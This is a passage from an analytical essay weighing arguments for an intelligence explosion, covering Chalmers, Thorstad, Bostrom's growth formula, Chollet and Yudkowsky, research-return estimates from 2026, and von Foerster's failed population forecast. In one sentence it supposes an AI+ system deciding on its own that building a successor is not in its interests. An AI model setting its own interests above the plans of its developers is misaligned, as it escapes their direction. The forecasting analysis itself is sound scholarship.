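Chalmers can avoid this second problem by basing the whole argument on design ability instead of intelligence, as his paper allows. But then the example no longer supports him. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Thorstad sees no reason to call the gap between Turing and an average person small. The proportionality thesis therefore loses its only historical evidence, though Thorstad has shown only that it is unsupported, not that it is false. Chalmers also needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach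 superintelligence. With steps of 10%, a hundredfold increase would take about fifty generations, which is still a long run to assume.

Chalmers argues that even if the gains in quality run out, AI+ systems could still become much faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thinks it would be very close to a superintelligence. Walsh repeats Vinge's point that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, but Chalmers is speeding up a mind that already surpasses the best humans, so the comparison does not apply. A better objection is that fast researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

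A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a good way to test this kind of reasoning. Suppose we train a superteacher who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train an even better one, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects a teaching explosion, probably because the capacity of pupils' brains limits what any teacher can achieve. An advocate of Good's argument can say that AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the pupil's brain, but the advocate would still have to show that nothing else limits AI design in the same way.

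### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom gave a formula for the speed of the process in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad reports it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula alone is close to a definition, since it equates progress with effort divided by difficulty. A forecast also requires assumptions about how effort and difficulty change as the system's intelligence, *I*, increases.

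Suppose the system does all the research on its own improvement, so that optimization power is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, growth is hyperbolic. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the greater effort and greater difficulty cancel out and growth is linear.

Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. We can recover these figures with a simple model in which intelligence doubles every eighteen months under constant human effort until the system contributes as much as its developers do. From then on, its contribution rises in proportion to its intelligence, while theirs stays the same. If *I* is 1 at that point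 and *t* is in months, this gives d*I*/d*t* = 0.0385 × (1 + *I*) × *I*. The model depends on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons into plausible scenarios that would not cause an explosion, restatements of the hope for one, and misreadings of history. In one of the plausible scenarios, a system could improve by absorbing a huge store of text, such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has this knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. This reply is slightly hasty, because no person has read the whole library, and a single mind that had might notice connections everyone else has missed. But developers have since done something similar by training language models on enormous collections of text, and the models became very knowledgeable without becoming superintelligent. A gain of this kind also happens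 only once, because a system gets little from reading the same library again.

Thorstad cites Bostrom's suggestion that a single software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap as a restatement of the hope, and objects that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. Yudkowsky describes a little evidence in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AlphaGo Zero, a Go program with a much simpler design than its predecessor, taught itself the game from scratch and within three days played far better than any human. So a new design can bring a sudden leap in one field. However, Go has fixed rules, and the program could find out which moves win by playing against itself. It also did not become any better at designing Go programs.

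Bostrom misreads the history of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that capacity doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would imply that recalcitrance was falling as 1/*I*. But Thorstad points out that research effort on chips rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The error matters less than it seems, because the effort per additional transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. Doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors about three million times over the same period. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's formula would still give hyperbolic growth.

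Thorstad's other correction, that more transistors do not mean proportionately more intelligence, is the more damaging one. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in ratings. Measured by ratings, recalcitrance has been rising, and the formula no longer gives even exponential growth. As with Hutter's chess programs, the disagreement is about which scale to use.

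### Whether one mind could do the work of a civilisation

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet disputed the idea that a mind can become much more capable on its own. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, surroundings, culture and tools. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and people with exceptional IQs today do not take over the world. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, but saw no reason to think that this AI could, on its own, create something greater than itself.

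*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology and other means. A modern engineer probably has much the same brain as a medieval farmer, but can do far more.

Chollet's essay argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. In his passage-by-passage reply, Yudkowsky answers that we do not live among all possible problems. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts a coin's next toss from earlier ones. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule does no better than chance on a fair coin, but it can estimate the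 bias of any other coin from the tosses alone. People are more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. Some methods therefore work in more real-world situations than others, and the theorem does not show that humans are the most general.

This reply is convincing. Chollet's remark that AI systems were hyper-specialised in extremely narrow tasks is out of date, since a single language model can now write software, translate and answer questions about medicine.

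Yudkowsky points out that even exceptional people have brains very much like everyone else's. Von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, so his failure to take over the world is weak evidence about a machine whose "brain" is a hundred times larger. Similarly, the fact that the most intelligent chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that people can't. MIRI's reply also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, an example of how adding people to a problem can be a very inefficient way of adding intelligence.

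The argument is less convincing on the role of civilisation. A chess or Go program can find out whether a move was good using only the computer it runs on, but AI research needs experiments that take time and computing power. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot do new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That would still be an extraordinary speed-up, but he gives no calculation to support the figure, and a sceptic could just as easily guess a twofold one.

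Yudkowsky and Chollet also disagree about history. Chollet claims that science has progressed only linearly despite ever better tools, and that self-improving systems in general cannot sustain exponential growth. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. That refutes the general claim, but the economy grew partly because there were more people and machines, so it doesn't show what a single system could achieve by improving itself. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent. His reply gives no evidence for this explanation.

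The AI results of 2025 and 2026 do almost nothing to settle this part of the disagreement. They show that one system can do many kinds of work, but people still build and run the infrastructure it depends on. Chollet's best point could hold even if a machine outperformed every individual human, because the machine could still be far less capable than the institutions that made it.

### Ceilings

Two more of Walsh's objections are about limits on any intelligence. He observes that physics constrains every machine and that complex systems may have other limits, as brain size seems to limit the size of primates' social groups. He concedes that we have no reason to think human intelligence is near such a limit, but he sees no more reason to think the limit is far above us. Chalmers would be surprised if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit. That seems right, and machines already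 play Go much better than the best humans. But if the limit were only slightly above us, the second premise could still be true while the third would be false.

Walsh's other objection comes from the theory of computational complexity, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose every extra town doubles the work of planning the best route for a delivery van. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about twenty more towns. Some problems have no general method of solution, however fast the computer.

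No superintelligence could overcome these results, but neither can people, and they do fairly well with approximate answers. Muehlhauser (2012) accepted McDermott's claim that a famous class of hard problems probably has no fast solution, but denied that this makes an intelligence explosion less plausible. Selmer Bringsjord had argued that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers similarly replied that mice and Einstein may belong to the same class, so there may be plenty of room above Einstein within it. Complexity therefore limits what a superintelligence could do without ruling out its existence. Recent AI results do not change these mathematical limits.

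### What could still stop the process

Programming ability might increase greatly without a matching gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, or to wage war. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He suspects that enough abilities are correlated for the result to be interesting, but treats the question as open.

He also divides defeaters into two classes. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or machines could create a more intelligent system but don't want to, or in which someone stops them. For example, an AI+ system might be intelligent enough to realise that creating a successor is not in its interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. He considered it entirely possible that people would prevent the research by legal,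 financial or military means, though it was not obvious to him that they could do so indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block the research, because that would make another country more likely to get there first.

Prinz (2013), responding to Chalmers, pointed out that the probability of superintelligence depends on the probability of defeaters. Small risks add up over many generations. If each of 49 generations had an independent 1% chance of being the last, the chance of completing the sequence would be only 61%. Someone could therefore accept Chalmers's whole argument and still be unsure whether superintelligence will ever arrive.

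The table lists the three premises along with the further assumptions that an advocate of the full singularity claim needs.

| Premise or assumption | Strongest objection | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| There will be human-level AI. | Current systems lack continual learning (Bostrom). | Blind comparisons of AI systems and human recruits over several months in unfamiliar jobs |
| AI will soon lead to AI+. | Skill at tasks is different from the ability to improve learning itself (Walsh). | An AI system that improves learning algorithms without human direction, and whose successors surpass the best people |
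| AI+ will soon lead to superintelligence. | Gains may shrink from one generation to the next, and the Turing example cannot show otherwise (Thorstad). | The gain in AI design ability over many successive generations, at constant computing power and human effort |
| One system can make progress that now takes a civilisation. | Intelligence depends on tools, surroundings and other people (Chollet). | Trials that give AI research far more or faster researchers but no extra computing power for experiments |
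| Better AI design brings better abilities elsewhere. | The abilities may not correlate (Chalmers). | Results in science and other fields from systems that differ mainly in their skill at AI research |
| No defeater intervenes. | People or machines may choose not to continue (Chalmers). | Enforceable limits on AI development, and the behaviour of AI systems that have the chance to build successors |

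## Testing the growth assumption with a model of self-improvement

The proportionality thesis is about the size of each improvement, but an intelligence explosion also depends on how quickly improvements follow one another. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. Thorstad directs his scepticism at these returns too. A simple growth model shows what each side has to assume.

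### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In Bostrom's example, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, takes 17.9 months. If growth were exponential, each doubling would take 7.5 months, and ten would take more than six years. Because growth in the example is hyperbolic, the last nine doublings take less than eleven months in total.

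Exponential growth can also be much slower than this. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and would still need 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most people who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, and then have to explain why the doubling time should keep shrinking.

### A model with two parameters

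Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of computers stays fixed. Let A be the level of the software, measured by how much research those computers can do with it. When A doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers.

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

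The left side is the speed at which A rises, L is research effort and δ is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much added effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth from a given effort by about 29%.

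When people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Here the software supplies the effort, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A and gathering the constants into c gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, derives the same equation. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

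The table works through three cases in which the first doubling takes twelve months.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% shorter | 16 days | About 40 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | About 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 41% longer | 22.6 years | About 75 years |

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, and the formula reaches infinity less than six weeks after the tenth. With λ = 0.6, it takes about fifteen years to reach infinity. Growth is hyperbolic in both cases, but a moderate change in one parameter makes the difference between an upheaval within four years and a much more gradual change.

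The twelve months for the first doubling is an assumption, and the totals change in proportion to it. If the first doubling took three months, the slowest case would take about 19 years and the fastest would take ten months.

Ten doublings is a plausible amount of progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings in seven years. In the 7.5-year case, automated researchers would start more slowly than that, and their average pace over all ten doublings would only match the average pace already set by a growing human workforce.

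### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists have measured research productivity in many industries, and it usually falls. Thorstad cites drug development, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Replacing the people with machines doesn't put those fish back, so he expects AI researchers to face the same decline.

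His best-known example is the eighteenfold rise in the number of researchers needed to keep chip density doubling, from Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Even Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* calls this perhaps their most compelling evidence. The count of researchers is partly notional because, as the OECD explains, it is the number of scientists that companies could have employed if they had spent their whole research budgets on hiring them.

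Bloom and colleagues use steady percentage growth from a constant number of researchers as their baseline, and say ideas are getting harder to find whenever it takes more researchers to sustain that growth. In the model, this means β is greater than zero. But an explosion is ruled out only if β is at least as large as λ, which is a much stronger claim. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while further improvements take more work.

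In the 7.5-year case, for instance, research productivity falls 32-fold over ten doublings, a steeper fall than the chip industry's, while research effort rises about a thousandfold. With λ = 0.6, this extra effort makes research 64 times faster, so the growth rate still doubles. Thorstad is right that even a slow decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. But the extra effort from better software also grows with every cycle, and he has not shown that it grows more slowly than productivity falls.

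We can apply the same test to the chip figures. If growth is steady, rising research effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives a return of roughly five, and an explosion needs only a return above one.

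Chip research, the sceptics' favourite example of diminishing returns, therefore passes the test easily. This means that falling research productivity is not enough to refute the singularity claim. The result doesn't show that chips could have set off an explosion, because a denser chip does not design its successor.

For AI software the estimates are closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published returns to software research:

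| Field or basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The returns in the three worked cases are 2, 1.2 and 0.5. The first two are close to the estimates for language models and computer vision. The third, the 75-year case, is more pessimistic than any central estimate, although Davidson and Houlden's range extends below it. Someone who thinks diminishing returns alone will stop an explosion needs a reason to trust the chess figure over the others, and chess programs are not the best guide to language models.

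### Bottlenecks

The model assumes that better software speeds up the whole of research. In practice some steps may not get any faster, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the consequence. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI can speed up nine months of work in a ten-month research project, the remaining month limits the project to becoming at most ten times faster, even if the nine months shrink to nothing. If AI makes those nine months of work only ten times faster, the whole project becomes about five times faster.

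Thorstad takes the nine-tenths example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and concludes that a single bottleneck could slow self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think that uneven progress will probably produce "growth spurts", in which AI development accelerates for a while and then stalls. If two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. Other improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

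However, Amdahl's law sets a ceiling on the speedup only for a fixed division of the work. If AI learns to do 99% of a project instead of 90%, the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Researchers can also rearrange the work, for example by running many more automated tests and spending less of their own time deciding which tests to run.

Tadepalli's model allows for both effects. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, automating nine tenths of them raises research output at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. He assumes they partly can, and takes the degree of substitution from a model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. By his formula, automating the same nine tenths could then raise output up to about 370-fold. The tenth still done by humans remains a bottleneck, but it would stop an explosion much later.

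Bottlenecks outside AI research count against a different part of the singularity claim, the sudden break in history. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects AI to be as big a revolution as the industrial one, but not to produce the growth that many people in Silicon Valley predict. AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, he says, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Such delays limit how quickly better software would transform the rest of life, though not the software loop itself, since improving a language model requires no clinical trial. Cunningham and colleagues likewise consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems keep getting better at optimising AI with little effect on the economy.

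### Whether computing power limits software progress

AI research needs experiments, which require computing power, or compute. If automated researchers have more ideas than they can test, extra researchers add little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. If the two are good substitutes, an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β, as in the simple model. If they are not, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

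The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, and these companies did. Their compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

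The result reverses if only experiments near the size of the largest current models count. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu then estimate the same figure at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

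Neither estimate deserves much confidence. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two ratios may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about the inputs.

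Tom Davidson of Forethought is among those who doubt that limited compute will prevent an explosion. They usually argue that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they design them more carefully and learn more from small ones. If a lab can predict how a large model will behave from tests at a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. The argument works only if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and nobody has measured whether they do.

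Compute may also be only partly replaceable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a middle case in which thinking has a weight of 0.7 in research effort, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If all other inputs stay fixed, only 70% of λ counts in the comparison with β. The 40-month case then takes almost six years, and the 7.5-year case takes thirteen. In the second case, λ is 0.6, and 70% of that is 0.42, which is less than β, so growth no longer accelerates.

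The weight for AI research could be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, even the fastest of the three cases stops accelerating.

Training compute may be a further bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop raising capabilities once they outgrow the available training compute, and further progress requires more chips.

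Companies can buy more compute, especially if better AI increases their revenue. A 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors includes this economic loop, which could allow an acceleration to sustain itself even if the software loop alone was too weak. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats AI software as one of several parts of AI development that could feed back on themselves. But a loop that depends on chip factories and power stations moves much more slowly than one that needs only software. Local opposition can also delay it, and contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

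### Physical limits and the time each generation takes

Thorstad argues that resource shortages and the laws of physics will slow any route to better AI. The smallest transistors are about ten atoms wide, packing them more tightly produces more heat than engineers can easily remove, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits make it harder to overcome a compute bottleneck by building more chips, but they do not refute the software model, which already holds hardware fixed.

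Software must have limits too, but nobody knows where they are. Hyperbolic models reach an infinite value at a finite date, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

The same essay identifies a limit that earlier models mostly neglected. Someone or something has to design, train, test and deploy each improved successor to an AI system, and the essay calls the time this takes the generation time. If a generation always takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. For growth to become infinite at a definite date, the generation time must shrink rapidly towards zero. In the 40-month case, the formula would require the twentieth doubling to take about twelve hours, which is hard to imagine if training a model takes weeks.

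This is a good objection to infinite growth but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion, because growth can be very fast and still stay finite. Each generation could bring a larger improvement than the one before, in which case growth would be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The essay gives the example of dA/dt = A × log A. If A has doubled once by some starting date and time is in years, it will have doubled about twenty times three years later, a millionfold increase. According to the essay, growth of this kind needs fairly special conditions when generation time is ignored, but a fixed generation time makes it considerably more likely.

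### The 2026 estimates

Several economists have tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in the human workforce or in compute. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed one:

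1. The return to research, which they set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.
2. The gain in capabilities from better algorithms. They estimated that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, by assuming that it helps as much as a doubling of training compute.
3. The increase in research effort from each extra ECI point, for which they found almost no evidence.

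They therefore calculated how much each ECI point would have to increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself, and arrived at about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 extra points nearly double research effort, just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in spring 2026, whereas the benefit was not clearly above zero in February 2025, and the ECI rose by about 16 points in between. From this they roughly estimated the actual increase at 9% per point, too low for the loop to sustain itself.

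The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The estimates they list for annual progress in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. The study that gives the lowest estimate also gives 2.5-fold for the largest runs, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. Tenfold progress would lower it to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. In the same calculation, these gains come to about 2% to 4% per point, below all of these thresholds. Labour is also only one input to research, so a company whose engineers become four times as productive does not get four times as much research.

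The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest figure may be higher. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic suggests this, since it attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI. Cunningham and colleagues say their result does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

By their figures, a thousandfold improvement in software efficiency, or about ten doublings, would add about 45 ECI points. That is a little less than three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. It would be a huge advance, but not obviously a thousandfold increase in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that the growth equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and does not directly measure intelligence.

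Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more pessimistic about the self-improvement loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the main estimate from Cunningham and colleagues implies a shortfall of less than twofold. The choice of productivity figure alone could account for much of this difference, since using METR's survey results in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would raise the shortfall to about three and a half to seven times. Naam assumes that current measurements are a fair guide to the loop's strength. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that a breakthrough could change the outlook.

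Garicano and Alex Imas, who studies the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, reached a sceptical conclusion by another method. They compared AI progress with research spending and found that each unit of progress had become more expensive. Using an economic model, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but as with chips, the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort. The rise in cost also depends on the unit used to measure progress. On the ECI, each extra point takes roughly 17% more training compute, so later points would cost more than earlier ones even if research productivity had not fallen.

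In October 2026, Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, published the most detailed estimate. He distinguishes efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks. A lasting explosion therefore needs a return above one on both efficiency and capability.

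Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency figure is annual efficiency growth divided by annual growth in the research workforce, 0.92/0.86. The capability figure is more speculative. He starts from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI research contains long and short tasks in the same proportions as METR's set of 96 tasks. This implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 60% figure could be far too optimistic if the hardest parts of research, such as choosing what to study, have no counterpart in a set of test tasks.

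Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published evidence varies. He also left out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. If either is a serious bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than in his simulation.

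Many of the explosions in that 49% would also be unimpressive. A return of 1.07 meets the mathematical condition for an explosion, but in the simple model with β = 0.5 and a first doubling of twelve months, ten doublings would take nine years, compared with ten under exponential growth. The 49% figure does not show how many of the simulated explosions would be fast enough to look like a break in history.

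Tadepalli's results and those of Cunningham and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop already sustained itself with AI's current help to researchers. Tadepalli asked whether it eventually would if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent rate. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and strong enough a few years later.

Both results depend above all on how fast software efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of Tadepalli's simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring this rate precisely would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than measuring all his other inputs together. AI companies could help most by publishing how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024, which outsiders can only estimate.

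## Judging forecasts drawn from trend lines

Many forecasters extend a line through past data instead of modelling self-improvement. Such a line can fit the past very well and still mispredict the future, as happened with a famous forecast of world population.

### The day the population was to become infinite

In November 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a forecast in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from about the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

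N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year, so the bracket is the time left before N goes to infinity. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7%.

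Von Foerster also had a reason to expect such growth. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as the bottle fills. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might master its environment better and grow faster. He was less serious about the exact date, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, and the date would have been his 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out.

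The table compares the formula with later United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

When the day came, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*. The world had about 8.3 billion people, and the United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

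The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explained to the Austrian press agency APA why the fit failed, as Tiroler Tageszeitung reports. The population had grown so fast mainly because fewer people were dying, especially children. Once child mortality was low, it could not fall much further. People also began to want fewer children, and the average number per woman fell from over five in the 1960s to 2.3, according to Our World in Data.

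Population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, less than three years after von Foerster's forecast, and has since fallen to 0.9%. The biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, observed that von Foerster's picture of population growth stopped being true at about the time he presented it, and that nobody could have known this then.

Under the formula, percentage growth had to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth fell for most of that period, but it started well above the required rate, so the total stayed close to the curve until about 1993. A plot of the growth rate instead of the total would have shown the break in the trend much earlier.

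Sceptics were too confident as well. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. It did eventually prove unreliable, but only after it had held up for three decades.

The episode suggests four questions to ask about any extrapolation:

1. What does the graph plot?
2. Who chose the points?
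3. Which other curves fit them equally well?
4. What would keep the trend going?

Von Foerster plotted a well-defined quantity and took his points from other people's estimates, but other curves also fit them. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a curve with an exponent of 1.17, which reaches infinity around 2100, fits reasonably well too. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. So von Foerster's formula was not a law even for the two thousand years it covered.

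Von Foerster's worst mistake was about what would keep the trend going. The economist Javier Birchenall says that he turned a temporary demographic change into a universal law, and warns against doing the same with AI. Birchenall is just as sceptical of depopulation fears. Extending Japan's present decline to the whole world gives an exact date for an empty planet, and he thinks nobody should believe that date either. Von Foerster may still have been right about the feedback between population and knowledge. Ediev thinks that larger populations may have produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive. But even if that feedback is real, it might not keep growth accelerating for ever.

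### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Growth that will level off can look exponential for a long time. The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, in which percentage growth falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate, N is the quantity and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by 1% of its initial value. At 10% of the ceiling, it has fallen by only 10%, so a quantity that started out growing 40% a year is still growing 36% a year.

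Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially double every year. One grows exponentially, and the other grows logistically with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
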